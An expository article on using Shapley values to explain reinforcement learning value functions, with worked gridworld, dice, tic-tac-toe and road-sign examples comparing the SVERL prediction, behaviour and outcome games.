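# Shapley-value explanations of reinforcement learning value functions

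## What are a value function and a Shapley value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead given the agent's current situation. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. A Shapley-value explanation of a value function treats each thing the agent observes as a player and the estimate as the joint result, and gives each observation a share. For a driving agent, the method might attribute −2 to slow traffic ahead and +1 to a green light.

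### Value functions

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A state could be a self-driving vehicle's position or a patient's health, and an action could be a direction of movement or a choice of medication (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

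A state normally has several components, called state features. For example, an agent on a grid observes an x coordinate and a y coordinate, and an agent playing tic-tac-toe observes nine squares. The explanations treat these features as players and divide credit among them. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state.

The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

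$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours quick success. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. In tasks that are sure to end, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

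Returns vary from run to run because the environment is usually random and the policy may be too, so a value function gives the average return. V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, even if its policy would have chosen another action, and follows the policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over all actions, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each action in s.

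*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a gridworld with four ordinary squares, in two rows of two, and a goal one step north of the upper row. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a further 10, and there is no discounting. An agent that always goes north needs one move from the upper row, so V is 10 − 1 = 9 there, and two moves from the lower row, where V is 8. If the agent's first action in the lower row leaves it in that row and it then goes north, it needs three moves in all, so the Q of that first action is 7. These values depend on the policy as well as the grid. If the agent wandered instead, V would be lower in every square, even though the squares and rewards were the same.

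Nobody can compute V(s) exactly for a large task, so the agent has to learn an approximation. In actor–critic methods, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the actor is the policy and the critic is a separate function, now nearly always a neural network, that estimates values. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from sampled runs. The critic's estimate can therefore differ greatly from the true V(s).

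Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured the gap between the critic's estimates and the true values in FrozenLake, a maze in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. A run returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the true value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. When they enlarged the maze and kept the training set-up fixed, the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate. They saw the same flatness in language models trained on mathematics problems. The chance of a correct answer, estimated from repeated continuations, could jump between one step of the reasoning and the next while the critic's prediction barely moved. Part of their explanation is that, when the only reward arrives at the end, every state in a run gets the same target, so the squared loss penalises any variation in the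 predictions within that run. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, add that predicting value is inherently hard, because the critic must both judge progress so far and forecast what a still-changing policy will do next. An explanation of a value estimate therefore explains the critic's output, which may differ from the true value.

The policy also determines the occupancy distribution, which is how often the agent is in each state. Chen and colleagues discount each visit by how late it comes, then multiply by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to 1. Beechey and colleagues instead use long-run frequencies (the steady-state distribution) and ignore terminal states. In their gridworld, the agent starts in either lower square with equal probability and passes through one lower and one upper square per run, so each of the four squares gets 1/4. Discounting at 0.9 would give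 each lower square about 26% and each upper one about 24%. The discounted definition can't be used when γ = 1, as in the gridworld itself, because 1 − γ is then zero. Under either definition, a state that the policy never reaches has probability zero, even if the rules of the environment allow it.

### Coalitional games and the Shapley formula

In game theory, "value" instead means a player's share. A coalitional game consists of a set of players, F, and a characteristic function, v, which assigns a number to every coalition, meaning any subset of F, including the empty set and F itself. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took v(C) to be the amount that coalition C can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

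Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority to pass. Let v be 1 for a coalition that has a majority and 0 for one that does not. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, since A and B have 98 votes together and C has 51 with either. The Shapley value measures how much each party contributes to a successful vote.

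Shapley's method adds the players one at a time, in every possible order. Each player gets credit for the amount v rises when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the player's average credit over all the orders. Three parties can join in six orders. In each order, the second party to join completes a majority and gets all the credit. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with 2 seats.

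The number of orders grows very fast with the number of players, but many of them can share a term. A player's credit depends only on who is already present and not on how they lined up. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula, in which |C| is the number of players in C:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

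The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of player i to coalition C. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The members of C can be arranged in |C|! ways, the players after i in (|F| − |C| − 1)! ways, and all the players together in |F|! ways. For party A the sum has four terms.

| Already present | Share of orders | Rise in v when A joins | Product |
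|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The shares are equal in this vote, but they can differ in other games. In one of Shapley's examples, two players each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a matching pair sells for a dollar. The left glove completes a pair unless its owner comes first, so that owner gets 2/3 of the dollar. Each right-glove owner gets 1/6, because a right glove adds value only when it comes second, after the left one. Shares can also be negative, because the formula allows v to fall when a player joins. This matters when the players are state features, since learning another feature often lowers the prediction.

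Reinforcement learning researchers also use Shapley values to share a team's reward among several agents. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for training and treats each whole agent as a player.

### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Averaging over joining orders may look like one reasonable recipe among many. The case for it rests on a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953. In the form now common, the theorem starts from four conditions on a rule for dividing credit:

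- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between the number for all players and the number for none.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share.
- Nullity: a player whose marginal contribution is always zero gets zero.

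The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with games in which some group T wins 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside T get nothing by nullity, the members of T get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to 1 by efficiency. Linearity then determines the shares in every other game, because every game (once v(∅) is set to zero, which changes no marginal contribution) is a weighted sum of these games in exactly one way. For example, the vote is the game for A and B, plus the game for A and C, plus the game for B and C, minus twice the game for all three. Party A's share is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

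Accounts differ on how many axioms there are. Shapley's original list had three, and Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, *Shapley value*, shows why three are enough. Its efficiency axiom says that if some group of players determines the worth of every coalition, that group receives the whole amount. This leaves nothing for players outside the group, so the axiom already includes nullity. The efficiency axiom in the list above is weaker, so nullity has to be listed separately. Beechey and colleagues remark that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but this is a mistake, because dividing v(F) − v(∅) equally among all players, including those who contribute nothing, satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but violates nullity.

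Linearity is perhaps the axiom least obviously about fairness, because it ties the division in one game to divisions in other games that perhaps nobody is playing. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) reduces this concern by showing that the axioms single out the Shapley value even when they apply only to the game in question, its subgames (the same game among fewer players), and the sums and differences of these.

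The theorem determines the division once v has been specified, but it doesn't help in choosing v. Shapley warned in 1967 that a characteristic function is "not always an adequate description of the game". For example, it can be too pessimistic if it counts threats that would badly hurt whoever carried them out. The parliament shows how much can depend on the choice of v. If the parties and their seats stay the same but a motion needs two thirds of the votes, A and B can still pass it together, but C's 2 seats no longer help either of them. The Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The total to divide is 1 under both rules, because the full parliament still passes the motion and the empty one still fails, so only the values of the coalitions in between have changed.

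Beechey and colleagues construct a similar case with an agent in place of a parliament. A vehicle turns right at a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. They describe two agents that always turn right when they see the whole sign and turn right with probability 0.5 when they see none of it. The first agent uses only the direction and turns at random if the direction is hidden. The second turns right if it sees either item. For both agents, seeing the whole sign raises the probability of a right turn by 0.5. The direction gets all of this increase for the first agent, while direction and distance get 0.25 each for the second. The agents behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but their Shapley values differ because they would behave differently if they saw only the distance.

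A critic needs every state feature to return an estimate, so it defines v only for the full coalition. A tic-tac-toe position has nine features and therefore 512 coalitions. For the other 511, someone has to choose what the estimate should be when some or all of the squares are missing. The resulting Shapley values will satisfy the four axioms whatever the choice.

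## How is a value estimate divided among state features?

When a coalition lacks some of the features, Beechey and colleagues average the critic's estimates over all states that match the current one on the features it includes, giving more weight to states the agent visits more often. This rule is part of SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), their framework for explaining agents. They call the resulting coalitional game the prediction game.

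### The prediction game

From here on, V(s) and Q(s,a) stand for the critic's estimates. The players are the features of state s, and the characteristic function is

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,V(s')$$

Here S is a state drawn from the occupancy distribution, s_C is the values in s of the features in coalition C, and p(s′ | s_C) is the probability of s′ among the states that match s on those features.

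If C contains every feature, only s itself matches, and the result is V(s). If C is empty, every state matches, and the result is the average estimate over all the states that the agent visits. This average is the baseline. By the efficiency axiom, the attributions make up the difference between the two:

$$V(s) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in F} \phi_i(s)$$

An attribution is an amount of predicted return, in the same units as the rewards. The attributions add up to the difference between the state's value estimate and the baseline, so a state with an estimate close to the baseline can still have large positive and negative attributions that largely cancel.

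For an action's estimate, one fixes the action a and averages Q(s′,a) over the same matching states:

$$v_{s,a}(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,Q(s',a)$$

The average uses the critic's estimate for action a even in states where the agent would never choose a, so it can depend on estimates based on little training data.

Beechey and colleagues explain the estimated Q-value of going north in their four-square gridworld. The estimate is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row, and the agent is in each square equally often, so the baseline is 8.5. For the lower left square, learning y first narrows the possibilities to the lower row and reduces the estimate from 8.5 to 8. Learning x first leaves one lower and one upper square, so the estimate stays at 8.5 until learning y reduces it by 0.5. In both orders y contributes −0.5 and x contributes 0, and 8.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 8.

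### Why use an average?

Beechey and colleagues justify the average over matching states with a standard result from statistics. Among all guesses that use only the features in C, the conditional mean has the smallest expected squared distance from the critic's full estimate. To prove it, let m(S_C) be the conditional mean and g(S_C) any other guess. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(S)-g(S_C))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(S)-m(S_C))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m(S_C)-g(S_C))^2\bigr]$$

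This follows from writing V − g as (V − m) + (m − g) and squaring. The cross term vanishes because, among states that share the same known features, m − g is constant and V − m averages to zero. The first term on the right does not involve g. The second is never negative and is zero when g equals m.

A network can be trained with squared error to reproduce the critic's output from states with some features hidden. Its optimal prediction is the conditional mean of that output given the visible features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses such a network to approximate the prediction game in larger tasks.

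The proof favours the mean only when error is squared; absolute error would favour the median. Another reason to use the mean is that the mean of a difference is the difference of the means, which isn't true of medians. This property makes it possible to divide the gap between two actions.

### A worked example with two dice

In a dice game that Beechey and colleagues devised, the agent starts with a random roll of two six-sided dice. At each step it may re-roll either die, both or neither. The game ends with probability 0.5 after each action, and when it ends the agent gets a reward of 1 if the dice total at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The two dice are the state features. There is no discounting, so the value of a state is the probability of winning from it.

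Consider the state (3,6), where the optimal agent keeps the 6 and re-rolls the 3. A 4, 5 or 6 brings the total to 10 or more, and the agent then leaves the dice alone until the game ends. If the re-roll fails, the game continues with probability 0.5 and the agent is no better off than before. So V = 1/2 + V/4, which gives V = 2/3, or 0.67. (Beechey and colleagues describe the optimal policy as re-rolling every 4, but this value requires an exception. A 4 beside a 6 already makes 10, so the agent keeps it.)

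| Known | Matching states | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| neither die | all 36 | 0.66 |
| the first die is 3 | (3,1) to (3,6) | 0.45 |
| the second die is 6 | (1,6) to (6,6) | 0.90 |
| both dice | (3,6) | 0.67 |

The estimate of 0.90 is high because the agent keeps its sixes and stops rolling once it has 10. In about 71% of its visits to states with a 6 on the second die, it has already reached a winning total.

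Two features can join in only two orders. If the 3 comes first, the estimate falls by 0.21, from 0.66 to 0.45, and the 6 then raises it by 0.22. If the 6 comes first, the estimate rises by 0.24, from 0.66 to 0.90, and the 3 then lowers it by 0.23. Averaging over the orders gives the 3 an attribution of about −0.22 and the 6 about +0.23. These sum to 0.01, the difference between the estimate for (3,6), 0.67, and the average estimate, 0.66. The attributions show that the estimate for (3,6) is almost exactly average because a good die and a bad one nearly cancel.

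The median would have given different numbers. When the first die is 3, the second is 4 or lower in about 59% of visits, and each of those states has a value of 0.36. Someone who knew only that the first die was 3 and wanted to minimise absolute error would therefore guess 0.36 instead of 0.45.

Beechey and colleagues computed the attributions for all 36 states and found that a die has a negative attribution exactly when the optimal agent re-rolls it. They suggest that attributions might help an agent decide what to change. But the pattern does not hold in their gridworld, where the y coordinate has an attribution of +0.5 in the upper row even though the best move is to leave that row.

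### Compared with which states?

The baseline of 0.66 came from comparing (3,6) with all the states the agent encounters, but the Shapley formula allows other comparisons. If we compare (3,6) only with states whose first die is also 3, the estimate with neither die known is 0.45. Learning that the first die is 3 does not change this estimate, since all the comparison states have a 3 on that die. Learning that the second die is 6 leaves only (3,6) and raises the estimate to 0.67. Whichever die is learned first, the 3 contributes 0 and the 6 contributes 0.22.

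The agent, critic and state are unchanged, and the 3 is still a bad die to have. Its Shapley value is zero because it does not distinguish this state from the others in the comparison. Two more comparisons show how much the Shapley values can change.

| Comparison states | Baseline | Attribution of the 3 | Attribution of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all states, as often as the agent visits them | 0.66 | −0.22 | +0.23 |
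| opening rolls, all 36 equally likely | 0.55 | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| states whose first die is 3 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.22 |
| states whose second die is 6 | 0.90 | −0.24 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.67, apart from rounding. The 3 compares better with opening rolls than with the states the agent usually occupies, because a good agent spends much of its time holding dice it chose to keep. A change of policy can therefore change the attributions even if the critic's estimate for every state stays the same.

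An attribution means little until one knows which states it compares with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to Miller's finding that when people explain things to one another, they normally answer the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison cases deliberately. They argue that if a program gives a student's essay a B+, the useful comparison is probably with essays that got an A−, not with every essay.

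Their loan example shows how an unsuitable comparison group can make an explanation misleading. A model predicting the risk of default gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28 and rejected the application. When the application was compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had 0.00. When it was compared with accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05, the number of accounts still had the largest attribution, at 0.11, but credit score and income rose to 0.02 each and debt-to-income ratio to 0.03. The borrower presumably wants to know what separated this application from the accepted ones, and the first comparison would suggest that three of the model's five features had nothing to do with it.

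Merrick and Taly could use accepted loans as the comparison because they fill in missing features without regard to the known ones. SVERL's conditional rule is more restrictive because, for every coalition of features, it needs comparison states that match the current state on those features. This includes the full coalition, so the comparison group must contain the current state. One cannot directly ask why (3,6) is worse than dice that already total 10, because no such pair contains a 3, which leaves no states to average over when the 3 is known.

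In practice, the choice of comparison often comes from a software setting. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines SHAP, a widely used family of methods and software package for estimating Shapley attributions. SHAP fills in missing features from a background dataset, and changing that dataset can change the explanation of the same prediction. For a reinforcement learning agent, states saved early in training and states from its latest runs would be two different backgrounds. Using a single reference input instead of a dataset does not remove the problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally.

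### Why average attributions are zero

People who study an agent often want one number per feature that describes its behaviour as a whole. In the prediction game, a feature's average attribution over the states the agent visits cannot serve this purpose, because it is zero for every feature, whatever the policy, as Beechey and colleagues proved in 2025. In 2023 they had used the same kind of average to define a global Shapley value for supervised learning.

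The proof takes one coalition C at a time and averages its worth over the occupancy distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v_S(C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[V(S) \mid S_C]\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S)\bigr] = v(\emptyset)$$

The middle step holds because averaging within groups of matching states, and then across the groups, gives the same result as averaging over all the states. Every coalition therefore has the same average worth, so adding a feature to a coalition leaves that average unchanged. A feature's attribution is a weighted sum of the changes in worth it makes when added to coalitions, so it also averages to zero. In the gridworld, for example, y has an attribution of −0.5 in the two lower squares and +0.5 in the two upper ones. The same argument works for Q(s,a) with any fixed action a.

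Beechey and colleagues say that the efficiency axiom implies that each feature's contribution averages to zero, but efficiency alone shows only that the sum over all features does, so one feature could still average +1 and another −1. Their formal proof uses the grouping step, which requires filling in missing features conditionally on the known ones and averaging over the same distribution that supplies the baseline. If missing features are filled in without regard to the known ones, a single feature's average can differ from zero when the features are correlated.

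If the dice game's attributions are averaged over opening rolls only, with the usual baseline of 0.66, each die's average attribution is about −0.06, because a freshly rolled die is worse on average than one the agent has had the chance to improve.

The usual remedy for the zero average is to average absolute values instead. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) ranks features of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man by their mean absolute SHAP value, although it explains the policy's choices and not its value estimates. One of the paper's three agents repeated a single action throughout, and that agent's attributions were all negligible. We should expect this from a method that divides deviations from an average, and it does not show that the features are unimportant to the game. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) objects that the mean absolute attribution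 has no theoretical foundation, which makes it hard to reason about formally. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes using the variance of a feature's attribution across inputs to check whether the feature matters anywhere.

Some methods divide the model's accuracy among the features instead of its estimate. SAGE, analysed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), bases each coalition's worth on how well the model predicts with only those features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages a feature's attributions for the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label, and shows that this average is the feature's share of the classifier's accuracy. Such averages are generally not zero, because the calculation uses the correct answers.

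In the gridworld, the y coordinate has a mean absolute attribution of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Always guessing 8.5 without knowing any features gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Learning y removes all of that error, so an accuracy-based division gives y the whole 0.25. The x coordinate gets zero on every measure. In more complex tasks, the measures can rank features differently, because squaring gives more weight to features that rarely matter but have large effects when they do.

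Cancellation can also occur within a single attribution. With Merrick and Taly's way of filling in features, an attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each member. In their model of bicycle hire, the hour of day had a mean attribution of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They recommend checking the spread before relying on the mean.

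### Dividing the gap between two actions

Someone who asks why an agent went north usually wants to know why north looked better than the alternatives. That is a question about a gap, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), and linearity makes it easy to divide. For every coalition, the average of the gap over matching states equals the average of Q(s′,a) minus the average of Q(s′,b). The game for the gap is therefore the difference between the games for the two actions, and the linearity axiom gives

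$$\phi_i\bigl(Q(\cdot,a) - Q(\cdot,b)\bigr) = \phi_i\bigl(Q(\cdot,a)\bigr) - \phi_i\bigl(Q(\cdot,b)\bigr)$$

In the same gridworld, we assume that a move into the edge gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. The agent goes north after its first action.

| First action | Q in the lower row | Q in the upper row | Attribution of y in the lower row |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 8 | 9 | −0.5 |
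| east | 7 | 8 | −0.5 |
| south | 7 | 7 | 0 |

North is worth 1 more than east in every square. Being in the lower row makes both actions worse by the same amount, so y gets −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0, and the whole gap is in the baseline. North is worth 1 more than south in the lower row and 2 more in the upper row, so the average gap is 1.5 and y gets −0.5 in the lower row. The minus sign means that the advantage of going north is 0.5 smaller than average there, not that y counts against going north.

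Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea under the name counterfactual Shapley values. They divide the gap between the best action and one alternative, or the average gap between the best action and all the others. They retrain the agent on each subset of features instead of averaging over matching states, and they set the worth of the empty coalition to zero. The similarly named *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) solves a different problem, in which the players are the actions in a run.

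In Shi and colleagues' first experiment, the best move on a three-by-three grid is always to the right, which changes only the second coordinate. Three squares have nearly the same value, but the attributions of that value to the two coordinates differ, with 3.2 and 5.8 in the first square, 4.3 and 4.8 in the second, and 5.5 and 3.5 in the third, where the first coordinate appears more important. Shi and colleagues also compare the best move with the next best by attributing the difference between the values of the squares the two moves lead to. These attributions are 0 and 2, 0 and 2, and −1.2 and 3.2, so the second coordinate dominates in all three squares, as one would expect.

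In Shi and colleagues' results, the gap attributions equal the differences between the plain attributions, up to rounding, as they must because Shapley values are linear. The paper nonetheless presents them as a new kind of Shapley value. The improvement comes from explaining the gap between two actions' values, and it is so large partly because the paper uses a zero baseline. When the empty coalition is assigned a value of zero, whichever coordinate joins first gets the credit for raising the estimate from zero to its ordinary level. Subtracting one action's attributions from another's removes much of that credit.

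A zero baseline can still mislead when applied to a gap. If the gap of 1 between north and east is measured from zero, each coordinate gets 0.5, although neither affects the gap. If it is measured from the average gap, both get 0. The zero baseline is for explaining why north is better at all, while the average baseline is for explaining why it is better by more or less than usual.

The results for Taxi, a task in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, are harder to interpret. In one state the best action is to let the passenger out, and the average gap between its value and those of the other actions is divided among the state features as −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2. If the baseline is zero, these attributions should add up to the gap, which cannot be negative for the best action. They add up to about −1.5, so either the baseline was not zero in this task or the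 estimates did not rank this action first.

### Why V's attributions are not a weighted sum of Q's

In general, the attributions of V are not the policy-weighted average of the attributions of Q, even though V(s) is the policy-weighted average of Q(s,a) and Shapley values are linear.

Suppose a sign at a junction points left or right with equal probability. The return is 1 for turning the way it points and 0 for turning the other way, and the agent always follows the sign. V is 1 whichever way the sign points, so the baseline is also 1 and the sign gets an attribution of 0. When the sign points left, Q for turning left is 1, but its average over both directions of the sign is 0.5, so the sign gets an attribution of +0.5. The policy always turns left in this state, so the policy-weighted sum of the Q attributions is also 0.5, while the attribution for V is 0.

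The difference arises because the policy's weights are themselves a function of the state. The game for V and the game behind the weighted sum are, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid S)\,Q(S,a) \,\Big|\, S_C = s_C\Bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

The first game uses each comparison state's own action probabilities, so when the sign is unknown, the agent still turns the correct way in every state in the average. The second game uses the current state's action probabilities throughout, so the average includes turning left at a sign that points right. Linearity applies only to the second game, because it requires the same weights in every comparison state. The two games are identical if the policy is the same in every state, as it is for the gridworld agent that always goes north.

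## How does explaining a value estimate differ from explaining a policy or its actual return?

The prediction game explains the critic's value estimate. Beechey and colleagues define a behaviour game to explain why the agent chose an action, and an outcome game to explain how much its success depended on what it observed. In all three games, the players are the features of the current state. The behaviour game divides the probability of an action among them, and the outcome game divides the return that the agent actually collects. A feature can get a large share in one game and a share of zero, or of the opposite sign, in another.

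### The behaviour game

For a coalition C, Beechey and colleagues again average over the states that match s on the features in C, this time taking the probability of action a:

$$v^{\text{beh}}_{s,a}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

S again comes from the occupancy distribution, and the average has the same least-squares justification as in the prediction game. The attributions add up to the difference between π(a|s) and how often the agent takes action a overall.

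In one example, an agent circles a two-by-two grid clockwise and observes the number and colour of its square. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. In square 3, the probability of going north is 0.25 if neither feature is known, 1 if the number is known and 0.5 if only the colour is known. The number's Shapley value for going north is therefore (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625, and the colour's is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Because square 4 is also green, the colour has a Shapley value of +0.125 for going west too, even though west is the wrong move in square 3.

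To balance this, the colour gets −0.125 for each of the other two moves. A feature's behaviour attributions always sum to zero over the actions, because the probabilities sum to 1 in every coalition.

When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a pendulum, no single action has a positive probability, so the game divides the policy's average action instead. Beechey and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this does not work for discrete actions. If left is action 0, jump is action 1 and right is action 2, an even mixture of left and right averages to a jump.

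The linearity axiom is interpreted here as applying to an agent that, at each step, follows one policy with probability α and another policy otherwise. The agent's attributions should then be the weighted sum of the attributions for the two policies. This holds only if all three calculations use the same occupancy distribution. Mixing two policies normally changes how often the agent is in each state, so the attributions for the mixture can differ from the weighted sum.

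SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) builds on attributions of the policy's choices. It groups the attribution vectors of many states into one cluster per action, looks for points midway between clusters, where the policy should favor neither action, and fits a linear regression to the corresponding boundary states. The regression serves as a readable substitute for the policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) explains that the original method works only with two actions. With more, a point midway between two clusters may also lie close to a third, so its position no longer determines the action. Qian and Zhao's version uses the trained policy to determine the action in each boundary state.

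ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary points and trains the substitute on every state the agent visited. The attributions still describe the policy, but they no longer help build its substitute. Both papers describe SVERL as an explanation of value functions, although the formula they take from it explains behaviour.

### The outcome game

The outcome game measures how much return the agent would lose if it could not observe some features itself. Suppose that the agent lacks the features outside C whenever it is in state s, and observes everything in all other states. In s it chooses actions with the averaged probabilities from the behaviour game. Together these rules make a new policy, μ:

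$$\mu(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} v^{\text{beh}}_{s,a}(C) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad v^{\text{out}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

If the average puts weight on an action unavailable in s, Beechey and colleagues set that weight to zero and rescale the others.

The agent's expected return is V^π(s), the value the critic tries to estimate, if it sees all the features in s, and the return of acting blindly in s and normally afterwards if it sees none. Outcome attributions divide the difference between these two returns among the features. Prediction attributions have the same units, but they compare the state with other states, whereas outcome attributions compare the agent with a less informed version of itself in the same state.

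The prediction game requires only the critic and a record of visited states. The outcome game also requires the environment or a simulator, because it depends on what happens after actions the agent would not normally take.

The relation between the games is simplest when a run can pass through s only once, as in a board game where every move adds a piece. The less informed policy then affects a single action, so

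$$v^{\text{out}}_s(C) = \sum_a v^{\text{beh}}_{s,a}(C)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \quad\text{and hence}\quad \phi^{\text{out}}_i = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi^{\text{beh}}_i(a)$$

where Q^π is the true action value and the second equation follows from linearity. The outcome attribution of a feature is the sum of its behaviour attributions, each weighted by how good the action is. Since the behaviour attributions sum to zero, a feature that only shifts probability between equally good actions gets nothing.

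In the prediction game for V, both the action probabilities and the action values vary across the matching states. In the outcome game, only the probabilities vary, and the action values stay fixed at those of the state being explained. A feature that reveals a lot about the agent's prospects but never affects its choice of action can therefore have a large prediction attribution even though its outcome attribution is zero.

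### Cases in which the three games disagree

The four-square gridworld of the earlier sections, Beechey and colleagues' Gridworld-A, is an example. In state 1, the lower left square, the y coordinate has a prediction attribution of −0.5 for going north. But the agent goes north in every square, so its probability of going north is 1 in every coalition, and its return from state 1 is 8 whether it sees both coordinates, one or neither. The behaviour and outcome attributions of x and y are therefore all zero.

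The −0.5 is y's effect on a forecast made by someone who already knows that the agent will go north. It does not mean that y made the agent perform worse or made it less likely to go north.

Tic-tac-toe gives the reverse case, in which only the outcome game produces nonzero attributions. The agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, and gets −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so every position it reaches has value 0. Every coalition in the prediction game is then worth 0, and all nine squares get zero attribution. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two squares in a line and will win unless the agent takes the bottom-centre square. The outcome game gives the opponent's two squares the highest attributions.

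Under the formula for states that a run visits once, a less informed agent that blocks with probability p has an expected return of p − 1, because it draws with probability p and otherwise loses. Each square's outcome attribution therefore equals its behaviour attribution for the blocking move, provided that both calculations are restricted to legal moves.

The zeros in the prediction game also depend on an exact value function. A trained critic would return small nonzero values, such as −0.03 in one position and 0.01 in another. Because the true values are all 0, its attributions would come entirely from its errors.

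The road-sign example has a run through two junctions and allows all three games to be compared in the same states. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. At the second it points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle follows the signs. Each turn costs 1, and reaching the destination earns 10. A left turn at the first junction leads to the destination by another route of equal length, while a right turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the run. Beechey and colleagues obtain these results, with the critic's estimates taken to be exact:

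| Junction | Quantity explained | Both items known | One item known | Neither known | Attribution of direction | Attribution of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| first | return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| first | value estimate | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| second | probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
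| second | return | 9 | 9 | 4 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| second | value estimate | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

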